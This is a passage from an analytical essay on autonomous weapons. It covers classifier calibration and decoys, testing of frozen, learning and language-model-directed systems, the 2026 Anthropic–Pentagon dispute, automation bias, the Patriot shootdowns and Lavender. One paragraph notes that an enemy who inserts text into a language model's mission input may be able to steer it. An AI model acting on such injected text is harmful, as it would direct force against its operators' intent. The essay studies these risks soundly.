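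Arkin also suggested that a human operator could monitor the robot's ethical reasoning and step in, and others proposed that robots could ask for instructions when they were unsure. Sparrow objected that this gives up two of the main reasons for having autonomous weapons, speed and the ability to operate without a radio link. He added that recognising when a moral question is uncertain takes as much ability as answering it, so we can't trust a machine to recognise that uncertainty if it can't answer the question.

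This last objection seems too strong. Someone who can't read Korean can still tell that they can't read a Korean sign. Software can often detect that its lens is dirty or that its sensors give conflicting readings, without understanding ethics. But Sparrow is right about the more dangerous cases, where the software detects nothing unusual and gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

Arkin later relied more on the argument that machines could do well in restricted settings and need only match human soldiers. Sparrow accepted that weapons might reliably identify tanks, aircraft and naval targets within a limited area, but he still worried about whether they could recognise people who could no longer fight.

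The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a much simpler rule for holding fire. A system must stop an attack, or ask an operator, if it can't finish within the intended time and area. It needs only a clock and its position to follow that rule, whereas the governor had to judge reliably who was a civilian.

### Why a confidence score is not enough

A weapon that holds fire when p is below 90% needs a good estimate of p. Image classifiers give each category a score, but a score of 0.95 for "tank" means a 95% probability only if the classifier is *calibrated*, so that about 95% of the images given that score really show tanks. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the true share may be much lower.

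Engineers can correct this by comparing the scores with the right answers on a large set of test images. But the correction can fail when the weapon is used somewhere else. On a test range with equal numbers of tanks and tractors, about 98% of the anti-tank weapon's matches would be tanks. A "98% reliable" label would be accurate there but badly wrong in the farming district, where the figure is 32%. An officer could enter the expected numbers of tanks and tractors so the software could adjust its estimate, but the new estimate would be only as good as her forecast.

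A classifier can also give a high score to an object that fits none of its categories. Suppose its only categories are tank, lorry and tractor, and its scores have to add up to one. If it receives an image of a mobile crane with its boom lowered, it might give "tank" a score of 0.94. That score means only that the crane resembles a tank more than a lorry or a tractor, not that it is probably a tank. Engineers can add a check for images unlike those in the training set, but they can't test it on every unfamiliar object that might turn up in a war.

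Abstention can still be useful despite these problems. Even if a score is wrong as a probability, it may be higher for most tanks than for most tractors, and then a stricter setting will prevent some mistakes. But an officer who chooses a setting of 90% shouldn't assume that nine out of ten strikes will be correct.

### Decoys and disguises

In war, an opponent also tries to make the estimate wrong. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and other countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. A test without an opponent may therefore overstate how reliable a weapon would be in war.

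The enemy might put out inflatable tanks with heaters inside as decoys. A munition that attacks one has made a mistake, but if nobody is nearby, the only loss is the munition. In the formula, such an error has almost no H, so counting it together with strikes on tractors would be misleading. An army that reported only how often its weapon hit a real tank would make the weapon look more dangerous to civilians than it was. Decoys could still lead to harm if the army responded by, for instance, giving each munition more time and a larger area to search.

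Disguise is harder to deal with, because the enemy can exploit a rule against firing when in doubt. If the munition never attacks anything that looks like farm machinery, a crew can protect their tank by covering it with sheet metal and straw. The old American manual gave a similar reason for rejecting the presumption of civilian status, which it said might encourage defenders to mix with civilians. But mistaking a tractor for a disguised tank may kill a farmer, which is worse than losing a target. This seems to be a reason to send something that can look more closely, rather than let the munition attack everything that might be a disguised tank.

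An enemy might even disguise a civilian vehicle as a tank so that the munition attacks it and the attacker gets the blame. The vehicle could then get a high score because the disguise is good. Using different kinds of sensor makes this harder. An officer who knows the enemy might be able to estimate how likely such a trick is, but the software can't do so from the image alone.

### Who has to have the information

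Lawyers disagree about whether a person must have the information that justifies an attack or whether the machine can have it instead. The ICRC wants people to judge whether an attack is justified before they activate the weapon, and says that a self-deactivation feature or a sensor-based fuse doesn't by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. Trumbull agrees that the law's duties fall on people. Others read the rules on precautions as requiring a certain analysis, no matter who or what does it, so a machine that did it well enough could satisfy them.

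The dispute matters when circumstances change after launch. Trumbull imagines a weapon that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours and may find its target, a tank, in an open field or in a town. In a town, the weapon's camera might record a crowd around the tank while the operator does not know anyone is there. The Protocol requires attackers to cancel the attack once the problem "becomes apparent", but it has not become apparent to any person.

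If the duty to cancel an attack depended only on what humans knew, an army could avoid it by making sure nobody was watching. One way to close this loophole is the ICRC's rule that choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse failing to take a precaution.

But the machine's information is not enough, because a person also needs to understand the attack. The officer would be reckless to launch the weapon into any town and trust it to work out whom to spare unless she already knew how well it could do this, which is the information that matters most.

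So it seems best to require both that the officer know enough before launch to expect the attack to be lawful, and that the weapon hold fire if it detects something that would make the strike wrong. The weapon can do this without assessing proportionality. For example, the officer could program it never to strike if it detects anyone on foot within 50 metres of the tank. This rule would spare some tanks that a lawful attack could have destroyed, and it would fail if the camera missed people indoors, but it would use information that she can't have at launch.

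The ICRC would object to extending this approach to attacks on people because it thinks no formula or number can capture whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting. It gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is helping the enemy, but he remains protected if he wants to sell the weapons for his own profit, even though the two thefts could look identical on camera.

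The threshold formula doesn't solve this problem, but it requires a reason to believe that p is high enough, and a picture of the theft doesn't provide one. The formula therefore suggests that the weapon should hold fire if neither the officer nor the software can estimate p.

### Should machines meet a higher standard than soldiers?

Arkin argued that robots need only do better than soldiers actually do, and he pointed to the attitudes and behaviour of American troops in Iraq to show that this standard was not very high. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers who would otherwise be sent, not deploying it leads to more civilian deaths.

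This test is hard to apply because nobody seems to know how often soldiers misidentify their targets. Working out the rate would require knowing both how many people they wrongly attacked and how many they correctly spared when in doubt. Even the number of deaths is in dispute. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) contrasts the Pentagon's claim of "a strong record of compliance with the law of war" in its report on 2025 with killings that the organisation considers unlawful. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, says that the military admitted its biggest incidents of civilian harm in years but has still not accounted for dozens of people harmed in 2025.

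The mistake behind such an incident may also have happened much earlier, when an analyst misread the intelligence, so these incidents don't measure how well an individual soldier recognises targets. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, connects intelligence analysis, and the cognitive biases that affect it, to the duty to verify targets. An autonomous weapon wouldn't remove these mistakes if officers used the same intelligence to decide where to send it. A fair comparison would therefore cover the whole attack, with and without autonomy, and not just how well a classifier and a soldier recognise targets in the same photographs.

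Sparrow rejects the comparison with ordinary soldiers on moral grounds. An army that kills two civilians for every ten combatants, on purpose or through negligence, cannot defend itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. He suggests that the standard for avoiding deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians is perfection, because soldiers are able to meet it even if they often don't. He also rejects an argument from consent, based on Brian Williams's claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. He says that people who must choose between two dangers have not freely accepted either.

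Sparrow seems right that neither the bad record of other armies nor a forced choice excuses negligence. But a soldier can take every reasonable care and still shoot a farmer by mistake. Perfection is a sensible standard for what soldiers try to do and how careful they are, but not for how often they are right, because then nobody could fight. An officer can be just as careful when she sends a drone, so Sparrow's standard doesn't imply that the drone must never make a mistake.

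There is still a good reason to require more certainty before a machine fires, and it doesn't depend on a special rule for machines. The revised American manual counts the risk to friendly forces among the circumstances that affect how sure an attacker must be. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint at night. A soldier who waits may die if the driver is a bomber, so B is large. If saving the soldier matters as much as not killing an innocent driver, the threshold is about 50%. If a robot guards the checkpoint alone, waiting risks only the robot. If protecting the robot matters a ninth as much as not killing an innocent driver, the threshold is 90%.

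The difference disappears if soldiers or families are sleeping behind the robot, since the bomber would kill them. It is also smaller than it first appears if the robot is remotely controlled, because its operator is already safe and should wait too. Machines should therefore meet a higher standard, and wait longer than a frightened soldier would before shooting, when they replace people who would have been in danger and when holding fire doesn't leave somebody else in danger.

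## Software that learns or cannot be predicted

To decide what confidence level a weapon's software must reach before the weapon fires, an officer needs measurements of how often the software is wrong. How useful those measurements are depends on the kind of software. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that an objection to one type of military AI doesn't always apply to another. If nobody can test certain software well enough to trust it with a weapon, the moral problem may lie in that software rather than in the lack of a human decision.

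### Fixed rules

Horowitz told Schneider that the Phalanx gun and similar systems run on "good old-fashioned AI", meaning rules that engineers wrote. One rule might treat anything approaching the ship above a certain speed as a threat. The same radar readings always produce the same response. Engineers can read the rules, test them one by one, and sometimes prove that the gun will never do certain things, such as fire outside a set arc.

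Tests can't show that the rules suit every place where a navy will use the gun. If a friendly aircraft approaches at the wrong speed, the gun may fire on it while working as designed. Two sets of fixed rules can also interact in ways that neither designer expected, as the booksellers' pricing programs did.

### A trained model that no longer changes

The newer anti-tank munitions carry a classifier that engineers trained on labelled images and then froze, so the software is the same on every flight. Horowitz calls this kind of software deterministic too, because the same image always gets the same score. But nobody wrote the rule that produces the score, and nobody can tell from the numbers inside the network how it will score an unfamiliar image, so engineers have to test it on many images and count its mistakes.

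This takes a lot of pictures. If the classifier correctly rejects 300 pictures of tractors in a row, engineers can be about 95% confident that it mistakes fewer than one tractor in 100 for a tank. In the earlier example, the weapon needed an error rate of one in 50,000 to make false matches as rare in the farming district as at the front. To be equally confident of that rate, engineers would need the classifier to reject about 150,000 pictures of tractors without a mistake.

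Even then, the result would hold only for tractors like those in the test. If every picture came from a dry summer field, the test would reveal little about how the software would classify tractors in snow or smoke. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them would have passed any test that used the same backgrounds.

Freezing the model still has a large advantage, because the aircraft flies with the same software that engineers tested. If that software turns out to confuse ambulances with troop carriers, the army can withdraw every copy, retrain the model and test it again.

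### A model that keeps learning

A weapon that keeps learning after launch loses this advantage. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) quotes the UN's disarmament research institute, which observed that such a weapon is "not the same system it was when deployed". Its software may have changed by the time it fires, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

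Learning also requires feedback, which is poor on a battlefield. A munition gets no confirmation that the last vehicle it hit was a tank. Drones in a swarm could share data from their strikes and count a strike as a success if the target burns fiercely. A tractor full of diesel also burns fiercely, so after a few mistakes the drones might start to look for tractors. An enemy who understood this could use decoys to train the drones to attack the wrong targets.

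Engineers could instead test the learning process by running it through thousands of simulated campaigns and checking the resulting software. They could also restrict what it may learn. A munition that could only become stricter about what it attacks would never attack a vehicle that the tested version would have spared. However, it might pass over a real tank and then have more time to mistake a tractor for one. Testing can therefore show something about a weapon that learns, but much less than about one whose software is fixed, unless the engineers leave it very little to learn.

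### A language model that directs other tools

A general-purpose language model is software, trained on huge amounts of text, that can write, plan and operate other programs. In a military operation it might read intelligence reports, send a drone to take pictures, pass them to a separate classifier and assign a munition to whatever the classifier finds. Just Security reports that the company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI that plans and carries out actions in several steps, working alongside human commanders. The Pentagon's classes of autonomy describe individual weapons, so it is unclear where such an operation fits. In this example, the munition only flies where the model sends it, and the model isn't part of any weapon.

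Engineers know roughly what to test in a tank classifier because it has one task, whereas a language model's task is open-ended. If the model chooses among ten actions at each of eight steps, it can follow 100 million sequences of actions, and the wording of a single report may affect which one it follows. Testers can measure how often it succeeds at the kinds of task they set, but they can't establish how it will handle a situation nobody thought of.

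Horowitz told Schneider in March 2026 that it was hard to know how to test language models for such dangerous uses. He also found it hard to imagine that a weapon run by one would pass the Pentagon's review. His doubt about the review concerned the models of the time and may not hold for better ones. The difficulty of testing will probably last longer, because a more capable model doesn't have fewer possible actions to test.

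Freezing a language model also achieves less than freezing a classifier. Even if its weights (the numbers set in training) never change, its behaviour still depends on all the input it has received during the mission, including its own notes. An enemy who gets text into that input may be able to influence the model. An army could reduce these problems by limiting the model to choosing among a few actions that officers had approved and engineers had tested, but it would lose much of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

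### Taddeo and Blanchard's definition

The standard definition of an autonomous weapon ignores these differences between kinds of software. Taddeo and Blanchard think that a definition should mention a system's ability to adapt, because this ability makes a weapon harder to predict and makes it harder to say who is responsible for what it does. They compared 12 definitions from states and international organisations and found that only the French and Chinese ones mentioned learning. On their own definition, an autonomous weapon is an artificial agent that meets these conditions:

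- At the very minimum, it can change its own internal states to pursue a goal in changing surroundings, without another agent's direct intervention.
- It *may also* be able to change its own transition rules, which determine how it moves from one state to the next.
- Its users deploy it to exert physical force on a person or an object.
- It can identify, select or attack the target without another agent's intervention.

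A machine's internal state is its configuration at a given moment. A gun that has stored an estimate of a missile's path is in a different state from an idle gun. A machine that changes its rules for moving from one state to another has learned something, because the same sensor reading may now lead to a different response.

Taddeo and Blanchard's definition leaves open whether a human is in, on or off the loop. They treat human control as a matter of how people use the weapon, since a machine that can run without supervision may still have a supervisor. They exclude landmines, which only react to a trigger, but someone who thinks the moral problem lies in the degree of autonomy has no reason to exclude them.

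### Does the definition make these weapons unlawful?

Lundgren and Wood reject Taddeo and Blanchard's claim that this definition is neutral. They argue that a weapon which changes its own internal states, and perhaps its own programming, would violate two articles of the First Additional Protocol. Article 36 requires new weapons to be reviewed, which reviewers can't do for a weapon that may rewrite its own programming. Article 51 forbids weapons that users can't direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they can't limit. If all autonomous weapons change themselves in this way by definition, the only reasonable conclusion is to ban them all, so anyone who accepts the definition has already taken a side.

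This seems unfair to Taddeo and Blanchard's wording of the definition. They require only that the weapon can change its internal states, and they say explicitly that a rule-based system can qualify. A gun that updates its estimate of a missile's path changes its internal state many times a second, and nobody thinks this makes it illegal. The definition doesn't require a weapon to change its rules, so it covers weapons whether or not they learn.

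But Taddeo and Blanchard invite the misreading. One of their examples of an internal state is the set of weights in a neural network, and a weapon that changes its own weights is learning. They also say their definition refers to an agent with some ability to change its transition rules, as if this were required. According to Lundgren and Wood, Taddeo and Blanchard's later papers use the definition to support criticisms that make sense only if the weapons keep learning. The objection is therefore stronger against how Taddeo and Blanchard explain and use the definition than against its wording.

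A definition also isn't obviously biased just because everything it covers is illegal. One can define poison gas by its chemistry without prejudging anything, even though the law bans its use. The problems with defining an "autonomous weapon" as only a weapon that learns would be more practical. People might mistake a good argument against learning for an argument against the Harpy, which doesn't learn. Or a state could agree to ban autonomous weapons and keep the Harpy. Taddeo and Blanchard themselves raise this second problem with Britain's old definition, which required a machine to understand its commander's intent.

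The minimum condition has a different weakness: it classifies some weapons oddly. A mine that disarms itself after 30 days changes its internal state without anyone's intervention, so it might count as autonomous, while a more dangerous mine that stays active for decades would not.

The two sides disagree less than the objection suggests. Lundgren and Wood also want people to specify whether a weapon can learn or modify its programming. They would add this to a basic definition when it matters, whereas Taddeo and Blanchard want the definition to include it from the start.

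### A ban on learning in the field

Lundgren and Wood say that weapons which learn in the field would probably be illegal to use and are "worth pre-emptively banning". Supporters of the autonomy view can agree. The officer who launches the anti-tank munition chooses the target profile but not the particular tank. If the munition can revise that profile, she no longer decides even what kind of thing it will attack.

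On the system-and-context view, the weapon should be banned because nobody can say how often it will be wrong. An officer can't fairly be held responsible for an error rate that changes after launch, and she can't judge whether a target match is certain enough to justify firing. For similar reasons, the ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons in general.

There is also a military argument for weapons that learn. In a 2016 paper that Taddeo and Blanchard quote, France expected lethal autonomous weapons to need learning because engineers can't program a response to every situation in advance. An enemy may also change its camouflage faster than an army can replace its software. But the army can meet much of this need by collecting data from each flight, retraining the model at its base and testing the new version before the next flight. Although this is slower than learning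 in the air, it lets someone check what the software has learned.

A ban would have to specify what counts as learning. A drone that adjusts its steering to the wind adapts without changing whom it attacks. A language model whose weights are frozen may still change its choice of targets in response to a message received during the mission. A ban that mentioned only changes to the weights would not cover this. A better ban would prohibit any change after launch that lets the weapon attack something the tested version would not have attacked.

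Even a well-written ban would leave most of the dispute unresolved, because none of the five weapons in the earlier comparison needs to learn in the field. The people-hunting quadcopter could do everything its critics fear with a classifier that stops learning before deployment.

### Why Anthropic refused

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion, reports that he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,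 on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

That day, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic would not knowingly put American soldiers and civilians at risk. He added that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, and that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help make the systems more reliable. A company that thought these weapons wrong in themselves would be unlikely to offer that help, so Anthropic's stated reason was mainly that the software was unreliable at the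 time.

Amodei also wrote that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons can't be relied on to show the critical judgement that professional troops show every day, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". This reason is harder to classify. It could be another point about reliability, but guardrails might also include rules about who may launch a weapon and who checks what it did, which better software wouldn't provide. He presented the guardrails as something people could build.

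Amodei used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. The Harpy has done that since the 1990s, but it contains nothing like Claude, so his argument about reliability doesn't apply to it. Anthropic was objecting to a kind of software in a weapon, and someone with the system-and-context view might make the same objection. Horowitz told Schneider that he found Anthropic's position reasonable, although he disliked the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knows what people mean by it. He thought the dispute was needless because, as far as he knew, the Pentagon wasn't trying to build weapons run by language models.

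The government's stated objection was about who has operational control. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche said in April that it belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted by Fox News in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Amodei (2026) had already written in March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that Anthropic wanted no part in operational decisions and that its two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

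Both sides have a point. Anthropic knows more than most buyers about where Claude fails, and it can warn them without trying to control what they do, just as a builder can warn that a bridge won't carry a 7-ton truck without trying to direct the traffic. But a ban in a contract takes the decision away from the buyer. A government that objects to losing that decision will object even if the company is right about its software.

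### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI, a rival company, reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, one of which is that nobody may use OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The ban in the published contract language is narrower. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or its own policy requires human control. Since US policy doesn't require a human in the loop, this clause by itself seems to permit some of what the red line forbids.

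OpenAI relies heavily on the fact that it provides its models only through the cloud, from data centres, and not on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. Horowitz told Schneider that he was fairly sympathetic to this distinction, because an autonomous weapon generally can't count on a data link, so a model that needs one can't run the weapon.

But a model in a data centre could choose 50 targets and load them into 50 drones before launch. The drones would carry none of OpenAI's software and need no link to the data centre, yet no person would have chosen their targets. The restriction to the cloud wouldn't prevent this on its own, though OpenAI also runs its own safety software and has security-cleared staff working with the department, and these might.

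OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy won't weaken the agreement, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was made. But in the weapons language OpenAI published, a date appears only beside the directive's testing requirement, not in the sentence about human control. This could matter because Trump has ordered an update of the directive.

It is less clear what other companies accepted. OpenAI asked the department to offer all AI companies the same terms and says that several other leading developers generally share its red lines, but neither fact shows what those companies signed.

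### The court cases

The government responded to Anthropic's refusal by designating the company a supply-chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on more than one law.

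The California court ruled for Anthropic in August and called the government's record of its reasons "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in the other case. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to a rehearing. These cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so they won't settle whether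 a language model is fit to run a weapon.

### If the software becomes reliable

Someone whose only objection to letting Claude run weapons is that it is unreliable should drop that objection once it is reliable enough. But how reliable it must be depends on the use. A model that can identify missiles over open sea may be far from able to identify fighters in a town, so Anthropic could consistently allow the first use years before the second. Wood and colleagues similarly say that we can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, because the context and the limits on its use usually matter more.

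Reliability also gets harder to measure as it improves. A model that fails once in 50,000 attempts has about an 82% chance of getting through 10,000 trials without a failure, and one that fails once in a million has a 99% chance. The trials would hardly distinguish the two, although the first fails 20 times as often. A company that loses contracts while it waits also has a financial reason to decide its software is ready. It would help if the company and the department agreed on the tests and the required results before seeing how the next model performs.

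Guardrails are a separate condition. If the weapon lacks a trained supervisor or a clear rule about who may launch it, the army has to supply what is missing, however good the software becomes.

When people are the targets, no improvement in reliability will satisfy someone who holds the autonomy view. They would reject the perfected quadcopter, but they should also reject a mine or a people-hunting drone with a simple classifier, because those also kill without a human decision. A company that refused on this ground couldn't limit its objection to language models. It would not object in principle to a model that shoots down only missiles, though someone worried about reliability might fear that the model would mistake an airliner for a missile.

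By contrast, Russell's worry about mass killing grows as the software improves. A company that refused because of this worry would have more reason to refuse once its software worked.

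## How much human approval protects

Requiring a person to approve each attack makes a weapon safer only if that person can recognise the software's mistakes and is willing to refuse. Otherwise the attack goes ahead much as it would have without them. Many people who distrust military software assume that such approval makes a weapon safer, and Anthropic likewise objected to weapons that attack with nobody in the loop.

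### Why people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a tractor because the screen labels it a tank. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

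Time pressure encourages operators to accept a recommendation without checking it, because checking takes longer. A heavy workload has a similar effect, since an operator with 30 targets on the screen can't look closely at each. Poor displays make the problem worse. If the screen shows only a symbol for "missile", the operator can't tell whether the computer's classification was nearly certain or marginal.

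Giving operators too little work can also be a problem. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working on the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. He says people are very bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

More accurate software can therefore make people worse at checking it. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a program is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator handles 20 a day. She will see a mistake about every 50 days, and by then she may have stopped looking for them. A more accurate program may still cause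 fewer wrongful strikes, but she will probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

People also trust machines too much when they have plenty of time to decide. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* gives the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to advice in a simple military task. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the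 adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. How often they did so after advice from the AI depended on their knowledge of AI and experience with it. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

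These rates don't measure how often people were wrong to follow the advice. In five practice rounds, the average participant identified 2.65 aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. When the adviser was well tested, participants also followed the human analyst more often than the AI, so some of the apparent trust in machines may be trust in advice generally. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake.

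In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, the cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

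Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and keeping a correct answer isn't a rejection. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, there should have been about 520 rounds with advice in total, and the study counts 516. The 8% and 18% probably understate how often wrong advice changed a correct answer, because they also seem to include rounds in which participants had already made the same mistake as the AI.

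Still, most participants didn't follow wrong advice when they could check it. In the harder rounds the researchers hid one of the aircraft's identifying features completely, so nobody could tell from the picture whether the advice was right, as is often the case for real operators.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had human crews. In the system's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, which puts the crew "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the crew is only "on the loop".

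The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. As it descended, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and believed they were acting in self-defence. The missile they launched killed both men in the Tornado.

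The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and without their communications equipment they had little other information. The inquiry also criticised the target profile, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and should have been much narrower for a war against Iraq. So a person made the final decision, but based it on almost the same information as the computer.

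After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley says they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. In the second incident, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found an American F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

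This is hard to reconcile with the Brookings account, in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking it. Hawley's version is probably more reliable, because he led the army's later work on what had gone wrong with the crews. If he is right, the officer approved the launch without realising it.

An army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he hadn't stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

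These incidents don't show that the army should have removed the crews. Without a crew, a Patriot in automatic mode would presumably have fired at the Tornado as well. People also make such mistakes without a misleading recommendation from a computer. The Defense Science Board (2005) reports a third incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

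### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a program the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza as potential targets. Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, which reprints part of his investigation, says it relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at one point its list of potential targets contained as many as 37,000 people. Fortune said it couldn't verify the claims of the unnamed sources.

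The officers said that early in the war the army didn't require anyone to check thoroughly why Lavender had chosen a person, or to look at the underlying intelligence. Longreads' *Lavender, the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes a passage in which one source says that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that the source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the target was a man.

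The army reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. This presumably means that one in ten people on the list wasn't a militant, since wrongly flagging a tenth of Gaza's more than two million people would have produced a far longer list. If so, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who weren't militants. Checking that a target is male would remove any women, but it wouldn't protect a man whom Lavender had mistaken for a militant.

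The Israeli military disputes this account. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military didn't deny that Lavender existed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. This doesn't directly contradict the officers, because someone who approves a target after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision.

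The 20-second figure is also in some doubt. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They also think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required. It therefore remains unclear how carefully people checked the names.

If commanders knew about the 10% error rate and accepted it, automation bias isn't the main explanation, because they weren't overrating the program. Better training for the people approving targets wouldn't change the commanders' decision.

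A longer check would also have been possible. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly a month for 50 people working eight hours a day. An army at war could spare that many people, though 20 minutes may still not be enough to find out whether someone is a militant.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

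The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in its 2026 war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, say that it reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Maven brought senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to reach them. Kahn and colleagues describe AI as a key part of how the United States struck thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, an army unit with 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq.

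These figures show that Maven makes targeting faster and cheaper, but not how long anyone spent on a particular target or whether they relied too much on the software. Some of the people Maven replaced may only have copied data between computers, while others may have noticed mistakes. These reports also don't link Maven's advice to any particular wrongful strike.

Horowitz told Schneider in March 2026 that he worried more about senior leaders trusting such tools too much than about autonomous weapons. He said the procedures, training and incentives that restrain soldiers in the field don't necessarily apply to senior leaders.

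### Are target recommendations better than autonomous strikes?

If the officers' account is accurate, using Lavender, which isn't itself a weapon, was morally much worse than sending a Harpy against an enemy's air defences. Yet strikes based on Lavender look safer on the loop scale, because a person approved each target.

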